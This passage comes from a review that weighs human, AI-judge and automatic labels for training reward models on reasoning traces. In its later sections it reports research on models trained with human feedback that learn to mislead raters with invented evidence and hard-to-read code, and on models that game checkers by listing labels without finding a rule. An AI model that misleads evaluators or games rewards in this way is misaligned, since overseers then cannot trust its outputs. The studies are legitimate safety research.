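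Labels from the smallest model were nearly as useful as those from the largest. People preferred the target model trained on the smallest model's labels to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%.

In another experiment, the team gave PaLM 2 Large two prompts, which produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and trained a target model on each set. People preferred the summaries from the model with the 78.0% labels in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. This two-point difference in agreement had a visible effect even though a fifteen-point difference had almost none in the other experiment, so agreement seems to be only a loose guide to how useful labels will be.

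A language model can also give rewards directly, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Extra-Small score each response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the trained model's responses to the baseline's 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful replies. For helpful replies, the scorer was the same model that training started from, so the model improved using only its own judgement.

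Training on human and AI labels together brought no gain. The resulting model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment and 71% for AI labels alone in the main experiment. Supporters can read this as evidence that human labels add little information beyond what AI labels provide. Lee's team was more cautious and suggested other ways to combine them, such as training with AI feedback first and then refining the model with human feedback.

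### More labels for the same money

Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4, at 2023 prices. At those rates, $670 would buy 1,000 human labels or about 11,000 model labels. One argument for model feedback is that the larger set can be more useful even if each label is less accurate.

The arithmetic favours model feedback if errors are random. In a simple model with two possible labels, a label that is correct with probability *a* carries information roughly proportional to (2*a* − 1)². One label with 90% accuracy is then worth about 1.8 labels with 80% accuracy, and the developer can afford eleven of the less accurate ones in its place. But errors that repeat across labels don't cancel out. If a judge always favours longer answers, buying more of its labels strengthens that preference in the target model.

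In *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on fact-checking, where the task was to decide whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with the source document. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 102,640 summaries, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They also trained the same small model on 5,853 summaries with human labels.

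On a test set labelled by people, the small model scored 57.4% without training, 69.8% after training on human labels, and 73.4% after training on model labels. These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on correct sentences and on faulty ones. Oh and colleagues estimate that five model labels are worth about one human label, because a quarter of the model-labelled data was enough for a score of 71.6%. But with half of the data the score was 69.4%, slightly below the result with human labels, so the estimate is very uncertain.

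Oh's team attributes the result partly to poor human labels. Where the original datasets reported Cohen's kappa, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.49. The lowest figure came from two doctors who checked summaries of medical papers. If people agree this little, a model's labels may be at least as reliable as theirs.

That explanation is weaker than it looks. About 70% of the human-labelled summaries came from a collection for which Oh and colleagues give no kappa. For the doctors' labels and some others, they also dropped every sentence the two annotators disagreed on, so the remaining labels were cleaner than you would expect from the kappas.

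Besides being more numerous, the model's labels covered more than four times as many documents and included a reason and an error type for each sentence. When trained without the reasons and error types, the small model still beat the one trained on human labels at checking sentences, but did slightly worse at ranking the systems that had written the summaries. The study is good evidence that a large, varied and cheap set of labels can beat a small human one. It doesn't show that a model's labels are as good as the same number of human labels.

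### Simulated human choices

Some researchers now use models to simulate the people in an experiment, including their disagreements. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), PaLM 2 Large gives each pair of responses a label between 0.5 and 1. A label of 0.7 means that 70% of people would choose the better response. The training method gives less weight to pairs near 0.5, where either choice would be reasonable.

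Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use simulated choices throughout. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to reduce the number of human choices that training requires. Its simulator is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator gives two responses the scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, and chooses the first with probability

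*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the first response scores one point higher than the second, the simulator chooses it about 73% of the time. Its choices between responses with close scores are therefore inconsistent, as people's are.

In the new training method, a model generates sixteen responses to each prompt, and a rater chooses between the two whose comparison is most uncertain. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach a level that required 200,000 with a conventional method. At Lee's estimated price, 200,000 human choices would cost about $134,000.

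This approach is weak because the same simulator also scored the finished models. The reported win rates measure how well the models do by the simulator's standards, and any blind spot it has affects both the training and the test. Asghari and colleagues reply that the simulator is much larger than the models they trained, so its choices are complex enough to make the results more likely to carry over to people. That is plausible, but only a test with people could confirm it.

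The prompts included writing, mathematics and coding, but the win rate combines all subjects. In one published example, the conventionally trained model made an algebra mistake on a walking-speed problem, while the model trained with the new method got the right answer. A single example can't show how well simulated choices teach reasoning in general.

### From conversation to reasoning

The main objection to the case for replacement is that most of this evidence concerns summaries and dialogue, and there are good reasons to be careful about extending it to reasoning traces.

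People's preferences are a large part of what makes one summary better than another, but they have no bearing on whether 60 − 38 is 22 in the bakery problem. Preference labels also don't test whether a judge can locate an error, which is the main task in step labelling. Fact-checking a summary sentence by sentence is closer to that task, but there the judge can check against the source document, and a new problem may have nothing comparable. MT-Bench shows that a judge can agree with people on most questions and still be poor at grading mathematics.

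Lee and colleagues leave to future work "granular credit assignment", which would include rewarding individual steps. They also say human experts should remain the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

One argument for model feedback is that expert step labels are expensive. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to avoid this cost by producing step labels without human annotation or reference answers. But the cost of human labels is not evidence that a model's labels are accurate.

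A better reply is that the early failures came from weak models and poor procedures, and that current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was. That should help, but GPT-4's failures showed that a judge can be able to solve a problem and still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

Supporters can also point to successful training on model-written checks of reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used a reasoning model to check solutions step by step, then trained other models on about 1,000 of these checks. The trained models were much better at finding errors than the same models with only a prompt. But the researchers kept only checks whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K, and they describe this filtering as crucial, so the training still relied on human feedback.

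## The case that human labels are still needed

The main argument for keeping people involved is that more labels from the same judge won't reveal the errors it misses. If a judge overlooks the bad subtraction in the bakery trace, it will probably overlook similar slips in the next thousand traces. Somebody who catches such slips has to look at the same traces. Models may label most of the data, but the labelling has to depend on at least a small set of human labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls human step labels a critical foundation, because researchers use them to check other labelling methods and as seed material for larger datasets.

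Good evidence supported this argument in early 2025. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges and reward models on ProcessBench. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general 72-billion-parameter model, accepted 90.9% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty ones. The stronger o1-mini located it in 74.8%.

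### Two sets of human step labels

Most of this debate depends on two datasets, one for training and one for testing.

Lightman's team at OpenAI released the PRM800K training set in 2023. It contains 800,000 labels for individual solution steps, covering about 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A single model wrote all the solutions. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because mistakes in those are the most instructive.

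For the ProcessBench test set, Zheng and colleagues chose 400 solutions to grade-school problems and 1,000 to problems from each of three harder collections (MATH and two olympiad-level sets), with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. Annotators had to pass an exam and a tutorial first. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed.

Among the solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three labellers agreed at once on 95.9% of the sound grade-school solutions, but on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems. The final labels are therefore the consensus of a panel that had reference solutions. One person reading alone would do worse, so we can't tell from a judge's score on ProcessBench whether the judge is better or worse than a typical human labeller.

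The benchmark scores two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × *a*_faulty × *a*_sound / (*a*_faulty + *a*_sound)

A judge that passes everything or finds fault with everything gets 0. A judge with accuracies of 30% and 86% gets 44, well below their simple average of 58, so leniency lowers the score sharply.

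### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Zhang's team, which also built ProcessBench, trained process reward models on step labels from different sources, starting each from the same 7-billion-parameter maths model.

The human labels came from PRM800K, which had about 264,000 samples after the team removed test problems. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct went through 860,000 solutions written by Qwen models, analysing them step by step and stopping at the first error in each.

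The third source was Monte Carlo estimation, which needs the correct final answer but no rater. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. The team tried stricter thresholds, but these gave worse reward models. The team applied this method to the same 860,000 solutions.

Monte Carlo labels can be wrong in both directions. If just one of the eight continuations fixes the bad subtraction in the bakery trace, step 3 gets a "correct" label. On a hard olympiad problem, all eight continuations may fail after a good step, so that step gets a "wrong" label.

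These errors are common. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels on PRM800K's test problems, using seven different models to write the continuations. The labels matched the human ones only 61–67% of the time. Larger models did no better than small ones, possibly because a stronger model is more likely to repair a mistake.

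The comparison by Zhang and colleagues gave these results:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy in best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. In all four parts of ProcessBench, the model trained on the judge's labels accepted more of the sound solutions than the one trained on human labels but located fewer of the errors, which fits the claim that judges miss things. On the hardest problems, it located 22.3% of first errors, compared with 29.8% for the model trained on human labels. PRM800K, the source of the human labels, contains only MATH problems, but the model trained on it still did best on both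 olympiad-level sets. Monte Carlo labels worked best on grade-school problems and much worse on the olympiad ones, where F1 fell below 20.

Human labels improved the reward model, but it still isn't good, because it locates only 29.8% of errors and misses or misplaces the rest.

### Why the order reversed in best-of-8

The last column of the table reverses the ranking. In this test, only the final answer of the chosen solution counted.

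Zhang and colleagues blame the test. They checked solutions by hand and confirmed that many with correct answers contain faulty steps. A reward model that detects these errors gives the solutions low scores, and may then pick a cleaner-looking one whose answer is wrong. A lenient reward model keeps the flawed solutions and gets credit for their correct answers.

Two other results support this account. Among the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, a model trained on PRM800K located the error in 38.2%, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels. Several published reward models also gave their lowest step score to the final step, where the answer usually is, in over 40% of the solutions they chose, which suggests they had learned to grade the answer more than the reasoning.

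The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is small. The gap between the human and Monte Carlo labels is one percentage point, averaged over seven sets of problems. Most of it comes from one set, Minerva Math, where they differ by 13 problems out of 272. Without that set, the gap is 0.4 points. No reward model in the table did as well as a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. At least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of problems, so much higher scores were possible.

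This experiment supports paying for human labels when the reasoning itself has to be sound, but not when a developer only wants correct final answers.

### Were the human labels really better?

The experiment behind the ten-point lead on ProcessBench wasn't designed to isolate the difference between people and judges as labellers, although the lead is often read that way. The judge and Monte Carlo labels covered the same solutions, but the human labels covered different problems, with solutions by a different model. Lightman's team had also deliberately picked solutions with convincing mistakes. If the judge had labelled those solutions, a model trained on its labels might have done better too.

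The model trained on the judge's labels also scored much lower than the judge itself. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, directly and took a majority vote over eight attempts, it scored 61.2. The model trained on its labels scored 46.5, and the model trained on human labels scored 56.5. Some of the drop from 61.2 to 46.5 may come from labelling with a single attempt, and some from reducing a written analysis to one score per step, neither of which would be evidence that people label better.

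Finally, the judge was an ordinary 2024 model that hadn't been trained for long reasoning. Later work used better judges or better ways of producing labels, and its results look quite different.

The judge in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model less than half the size of the one Zhang's team used. Active learning means labeling the examples that the model being trained is most uncertain about. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B beat every reward model in the comparison, including ones with 72 billion parameters, so a model could learn more from its labels.

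Other teams dropped the reference answers or the step labels. *ScalePRM* had a model verify each solution many times and kept the step labels where the model's verdicts were consistent. That worked slightly better than showing the verifier a reference answer, which gave an F1 of 66.4. *FreePRM* (2025) used no step labels of any kind, only problems with their final answers.

| Reward model | Where its step labels came from | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
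|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| *FreePRM* | None | 53.0 |
| Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo, corrected by a judge | 57.4 |
| *ScalePRM* | Repeated verification by a model | 67.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, final 7B model | Monte Carlo and a judge, where they agreed | 73.5 |
| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* | QwQ-32B | 75.0 |

By this measure, model step labels overtook human ones within months. Training on model labels can now produce a reward model that is better at finding errors in competition mathematics than one trained on PRM800K, and today's judges are much stronger than QwQ-32B.

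That is a weaker claim than saying that a judge's labels are better than human labels of the same traces. None of these teams trained one model on human labels and another on a strong judge's labels of the same solutions. The scores also reflect differences in data and design that have little to do with who labelled the solutions. *GenPRM* (2025), for example, trained a reward model to reason in writing before it scores a step. Its 7-billion-parameter version, trained on only 23,000 examples, overtook Zhang's 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 78.3, when it took a majority vote over several attempts.

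These studies also depend on human labels. Every score in the table measures agreement with ProcessBench's annotators. Without their work, we wouldn't know that QwQ-32B was a better labeller than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, or that Monte Carlo labels fail on olympiad problems. Pandit and colleagues likewise needed their 500 hours of annotation to discover that many open verifiers fall well short of the larger proprietary ones on harder, recent open-ended problems.

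The defensible case for human labels is now mostly about how to check whether a judge's labels can be trusted, rather than who should label the training data, as it once was. ProcessBench acknowledges that its labels may contain mistakes, especially on the harder problems. Such mistakes matter more as judges improve, because when a judge scores in the high eighties, as o1-mini did, some of the errors counted against it may be the annotators' mistakes.

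### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Most people who hold this position today favour a mix of human and AI labels over having humans label everything. How the two are combined matters, since Lee's team got no gain from simply pooling human and AI preference labels.

The cheapest mixture of methods uses no people to label the data. In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the model judge and the Monte Carlo estimate put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

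The method relies on the two sources making different mistakes. A judge may overlook a subtle error because the step reads well. A Monte Carlo label is wrong when the continuations recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. If each source correctly sorts 80% of traces into sound and flawed, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of traces, and 94% of the agreed labels will be right. The improvement shrinks if both tend to fail on the same traces, which is likely for hard problems.

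In the experiment, the filtered labels trained a much better error-finder than the full set of Monte Carlo labels, and did about as well as the full set of judge labels. Compared with using the judge alone, filtering reduced the amount of data needed but did not improve accuracy. It did help at a larger scale, when the team filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million and the filtered half trained better reward models than all 3 million. The final models used filtered labels, and the 7-billion-parameter model beat the model trained on human labels by 17 points.

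*Athena* (2025) describes a variant that needs no judge. A weak and a strong model both produce Monte Carlo labels, and the filter keeps the steps on which they agree. If a weak model can still reach the right answer from a step, the step is less likely to contain an error that only a clever continuation could repair. *Athena* checked the labels for 50 problems against PRM800K and found a significant improvement. This check relied on labels people had made earlier, although people had no part in producing the new ones.

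Xie and colleagues use a judge to correct Monte Carlo labels instead of discarding them. Their judge reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later passage explicitly takes back the step in question. If so, the continuation no longer counts in the step's favour. This spares the judge the harder task of deciding whether the step is right. On the bakery problem, a continuation containing "wait, 60 − 38 is 22" would no longer count as evidence for step 3.

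With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised the labels' F1 score against the human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The trained reward model's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie's team then let the reward model revise labels that conflicted strongly with its own predictions and retrained it several times, which raised its average F1 to 57.4. But even the corrected labels matched PRM800K's human labels only about 67–69% of the time.

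### Sending doubtful traces to people

Filtering throws away the traces on which the methods disagree, which are probably the ones a reward model could learn the most from. People could label those traces instead.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, built a test set this way. It contains 3,872 reasoning traces about audio recordings, with 23,497 labelled steps. A typical mistake is to describe a dog barking in a clip that has no dog. The labelling went as follows:

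1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus separately label every step as correct or as one of six types of error.
2. If they agree on everything, the trace passes. People check only a random sample of these traces.
3. If they disagree a little, two people label the trace independently, and a third settles any dispute. The team discards the trace if all three give different labels.
4. If they disagree a lot, someone first checks whether the trace is usable. Usable traces then go through the same human review.

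The team chose models from different companies so that they would be less likely to share blind spots. Defenders of human labels worry that a judge will share the target model's misconceptions, and the study's results give that worry some support. The two best open judges, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, were noticeably worse at finding errors in their own traces than in other models' traces. The comparison isn't perfect, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot.

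The scheme is only as good as the traces that pass without review, because a mistake that both models make never reaches a person. Two people independently reviewed 200 passed traces and agreed with each other on the position of errors over 95% of the time and on their type over 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' labels were reliable, but it only shows that the traces were easy for people to agree on. The paper doesn't report how often the two people agreed with the models, which would be more useful. It also doesn't give the size of each group, so we can't calculate how much human work the routing saved.

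### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A small set of human labels can also be used to check a model's labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, used QwQ-32B to label reasoning steps and compared its labels with human labels on 50 traces. The two agreed on 84% of steps. With so few traces, and no figure for how often two people would agree, it's hard to tell whether 84% is good. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked a further 500 samples, so even in the audit people did only a small share of the work.

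An audit can reveal that a judge is too lenient, and a statistical model can then adjust for it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge's scores are stretched or shifted. With two labels, the method is short:

1. Get the probability *p* that the judge calls a trace sound, either directly from the model or by asking many times.
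2. Convert it to a score, *Z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Use the human labels to fit the two numbers *β* and *α* in

P(a person calls it sound) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Z*/*β* − *α*)))

Suppose the fit gives 1/*β* = 0.8 and *α* = 1, meaning the judge is lenient and slightly overconfident. If the judge gives a trace a 90% chance of being sound, the corrected chance is 68%. If it gives a trace a 60% chance, the corrected chance is 34%, which changes the label from "sound" to "flawed".

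Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with six judges and between 20 and 320 human labels. On average, the corrected judges predicted human ratings more accurately than the raw ones and gave more realistic probabilities. The correction always did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and clearly better on one of the two datasets. Putting human-labelled examples into the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

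Those datasets contained chatbot answers and rubric-graded tasks, and the method would help less with reasoning traces. The formula can lower all of a judge's scores, but it can't change their order. If the judge scores a faulty bakery trace above a correct one, the faulty trace will still score higher after correction, and best-of-N will still pick the wrong trace. The full model can change the order by including other features of the text, such as its length, but none of them measures whether 60 − 38 is 22. The researchers also found that the systematic differences between judges and people weren't statistically significant on technical questions, although the sample was small. Mathematics may have less bias of this kind to correct, and the main problem there is missed errors.

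A more ambitious approach is to teach the judge why people gave the ratings they did. Annotators rarely write down their reasons, so *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model to invent them. The model rated each item up to 16 times, with an explanation each time, and the researchers kept the first explanation whose rating matched the human one.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter judge on the explanations and ratings. Its average agreement with people over eight rating tasks, measured by Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the ratings alone gave 0.191, no better than the judge before fine-tuning. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained a separate model for each task when they included explanations, but a single model for all tasks when they used ratings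 alone. The gains were also uneven, and tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048 on the task of rating how engaging short stories were.

The other experiment changed only the instructions. A language model read a sample of up to 60 explanations per rating level and rewrote the annotation guidelines to be more specific. Four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then rated the same items with the old and the new guidelines. Their average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. This method used a few hundred human ratings per task, required no training, and gave better agreement than the fine-tuned small judge.

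The items were essays, stories, summaries, translations and chatbot replies, and much of the difficulty in judging these is guessing what the raters valued. Clearer guidelines should help with reasoning traces when the convention is unclear, as in step 4 of the bakery problem. They are less likely to help a judge that misses the subtraction error in step 3.

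## The case that correctness, not human agreement, is the right standard

Both sides of the argument over human labels assume that a better judge is one whose verdicts are closer to people's. A third group disagrees, because developers want sound reasoning and a person's approval is only a sign of it, which makes people a kind of proxy too. If three tired annotators all miss the bad subtraction in the bakery trace, measuring agreement with them makes a judge that catches the error look less reliable than one that also misses it.

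Scoring judges by their agreement with people can favour a less accurate judge. Suppose people correctly label 80% of traces as sound or flawed. A judge that is never wrong will agree with them on 80% of traces, while a judge that copies all their labels, including the mistakes, will agree on 100%.

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader version of this argument in 2025, in a passage that Xu (2025) quotes in *The Policy Cliff*. They object that rewards for language models usually come from "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether an action is good. They write that models trained this way "are not directly grounded in the reality of the world".

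### How well people judge reasoning

Careful annotators still make many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Even ProcessBench's annotators needed reference solutions.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes people's mistakes more common. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Its reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers.

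The researchers sampled 250 questions and hired 35 people to evaluate the model's answers before and after training. Each rater saw the passage, the chosen answer and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from other readers, who had no time limit.

After training, raters approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points. Raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for whichever answer it gave.

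A second experiment used programming problems, with raters who had ten minutes and could run the code. During training, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Training raised approval by 14.3 points with little change in correctness, and it made the programs harder to read. One program passed every test its rater wrote but failed 73% of the official ones.

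The result for the passages is much weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred tokens during training. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When Chandna's team supplied the full story and switched to a newer Llama model that could fit it, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main cause.

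Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't check long documents either. But the original paper doesn't mention this, and few readers would have guessed it. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and used no human raters. They found milder cuts in the programming experiment, affecting about a third of the problems, but didn't rerun that experiment.

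The evidence about the raters is stronger. Before the model had any of this training, people who could see the whole passage misjudged 40.8% of its answers, while guessing would have misjudged about 50%. They had only three minutes, which isn't long enough to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. However, Wen and colleagues point out that much of the preference data used in training comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a comparison.

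### Testing judges on correctness

If people are unreliable on hard problems, a judge's agreement with them is a poor test of the judge. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead tested judges on pairs of responses, one objectively right and the other wrong. They argue that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt an answer. "Madrid" is better than either, even if the response is clumsily worded.

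Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response from GPT-4o to the same hard question. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and its answers were checked against a key or a set of tests. Questions it always got right or always got wrong were dropped. Because one model wrote both responses, differences in style give a judge little help. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. As with MT-Bench, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and it gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict.

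GPT-4o scored 56.6% with its better prompt. A judge that flipped a coin each time would contradict itself on half the pairs and score only 25%, so Tan and colleagues understate the result when they call it slightly better than random guessing. Still, nobody should want a labeller that fails on more than 40% of pairs.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini reached 80.9% on the same test, and the highest published scores are now above 90%. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which has the judge compare responses using a rubric adapted to each pair, reports 93.3% with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 89.5% with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

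JudgeBench also shows how closely a model's ability to judge answers depends on its ability to solve the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. In coding, however, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. Models also had particular trouble judging their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude's responses, Claude's score dropped to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's dropped only to 53.9%. This weakness matters to any developer who has a model label its own traces.

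A judge that does well by one standard may do badly by another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, on the human preferences in MT-Bench, and on a third benchmark. The largest shift in a judge's ranking between benchmarks was 14 places, which is enough that a developer shouldn't choose a judge of correctness by its agreement with human preferences.

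High scores on JudgeBench don't guarantee accuracy elsewhere either. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on tasks in which a model has to call software tools. Without a reference answer, every judge levelled off at 77–82% accuracy on the hard tasks, whatever its size. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), all 26 judges were sensitive to changes that don't affect whether a program works, such as reordering the responses, renaming variables and adding misleading comments.

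### Clear traces and useful traces

People may also prefer traces that are easy to follow, which aren't necessarily the ones a model learns most from. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared the two qualities by fine-tuning models on several kinds of traces and asking people to rate the traces.

Models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate, but people rated those traces lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness, and found them the most frustrating to read. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the same traces were easier to follow, but training on them produced less accurate models. The clearest traces, which came from an algorithm that generated correct reasoning, improved accuracy the least.

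A proxy that perfectly imitated these ratings would have ranked the worst training data highest. But people rated the traces for clarity, so the ratings can't show that people misjudge correctness. The result also counts against using correctness as the only standard, because the algorithm's traces were correct and the models trained on them were still the weakest. The traces differed in length and style as well as clarity, so it is hard to tell why R1's worked best.

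### Rewards from answer keys, tests and proof checkers

The practical alternative to human approval is to have a program check the result. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer from the trace and compares it with a key. For code, it runs a set of tests. The trace gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. It is inexpensive, and it gives no reward for a persuasive argument that reaches a wrong answer.

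Wen's team tried such rewards in a smaller follow-up. The resulting models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained to win approval.

These checkers also make errors, which Gupta and Joshi compare across 58 studies. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct work, for example because the trace has "0.5" and the key has "1/2". In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. A model used as the checker tends to accept wrong answers instead. On one set of competition problems, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

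Software tests also tend to miss errors, since a program that fails only on unusual inputs will pass if no test includes them. In 28.5% of tasks in a sample of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

Proof checkers are stricter because they verify every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*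 (November 2026). No panel of annotators could have read that much, and the proof's validity didn't depend on anyone finding it convincing.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they had in mind, because Lean only certifies that the proof establishes the statement. This is manageable for one famous conjecture but harder for large collections of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

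Reference solutions can also help train better judges. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that a 72-billion-parameter judge often approved flawed solutions without a reference. They therefore had it analyse a correct solution before criticising and correcting another one. They kept the criticisms whose corrections passed a second check and trained the judge on them without the reference. Its average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on a test that required finding and correcting the first error.

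No person labelled any steps for this training, but the second check came from the same model working without a reference, which is how it had approved flawed solutions earlier. The method also produced less data for olympiad problems, where judges need the most help. Of those examples, 27% passed both stages, compared with 92% of grade-school ones.

### Where checking the answer isn't enough

A correct answer can rest on faulty steps, as when two mistakes in the bakery trace cancel out. Xu explains that training won't necessarily correct this, because the sound trace and the lucky one earn the same reward of 1 if both end in 11 bags. The model may then settle on whichever kind is easier to produce, which Xu calls the "clever slacker" problem.

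Xu also proves that when several actions tie for the best reward, a tiny change in the reward can cause an abrupt switch from one to another. A developer can use this to break the tie deliberately:

*R* = *R*_answer + *ε* *R*_steps

Suppose *R*_answer and *R*_steps are each 0 or 1, and *ε* is 0.1. A trace with sound steps and the right answer earns 1.1, one that reaches the right answer through unsound steps earns 1, and one with sound steps but a wrongly copied answer earns 0.1. Correct answers still earn more than wrong ones, but the reward now also favours reaching them through sound steps. This result assumes ideal optimisation, and real training may not find the best policy. It also leaves open where *R*_steps comes from. Unless the reasoning is in a formal language, a person or a judge has to read the steps, so the reward again depends on the kind of judgement that checkable answers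 were meant to avoid.

Models exploit this gap in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model is supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule predicts. Models trained on it learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

Much useful work, such as writing a persuasive legal argument or a sensible research plan, has no checkable answer. Developers have extended automatic rewards to medicine and open-ended writing by having a judge score each response against a rubric. But the judge can misapply a criterion, or the criterion itself can be bad, and finding bad criteria takes human judgement.

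### Does the trace show the real reasoning?

Labelling steps is only worthwhile if the steps have something to do with the answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this on 12 open models by planting flawed reasoning at the start of a model's trace and letting the model continue. To pass, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent, or explain any change of position, both with and without the planted text. The planted text also had to change the model's reasoning or answer. For example, if the planted text states that the bakery has 32 rolls left, and the model accepts this in its reasoning but then answers "11 bags" without explaining the change, it fails.

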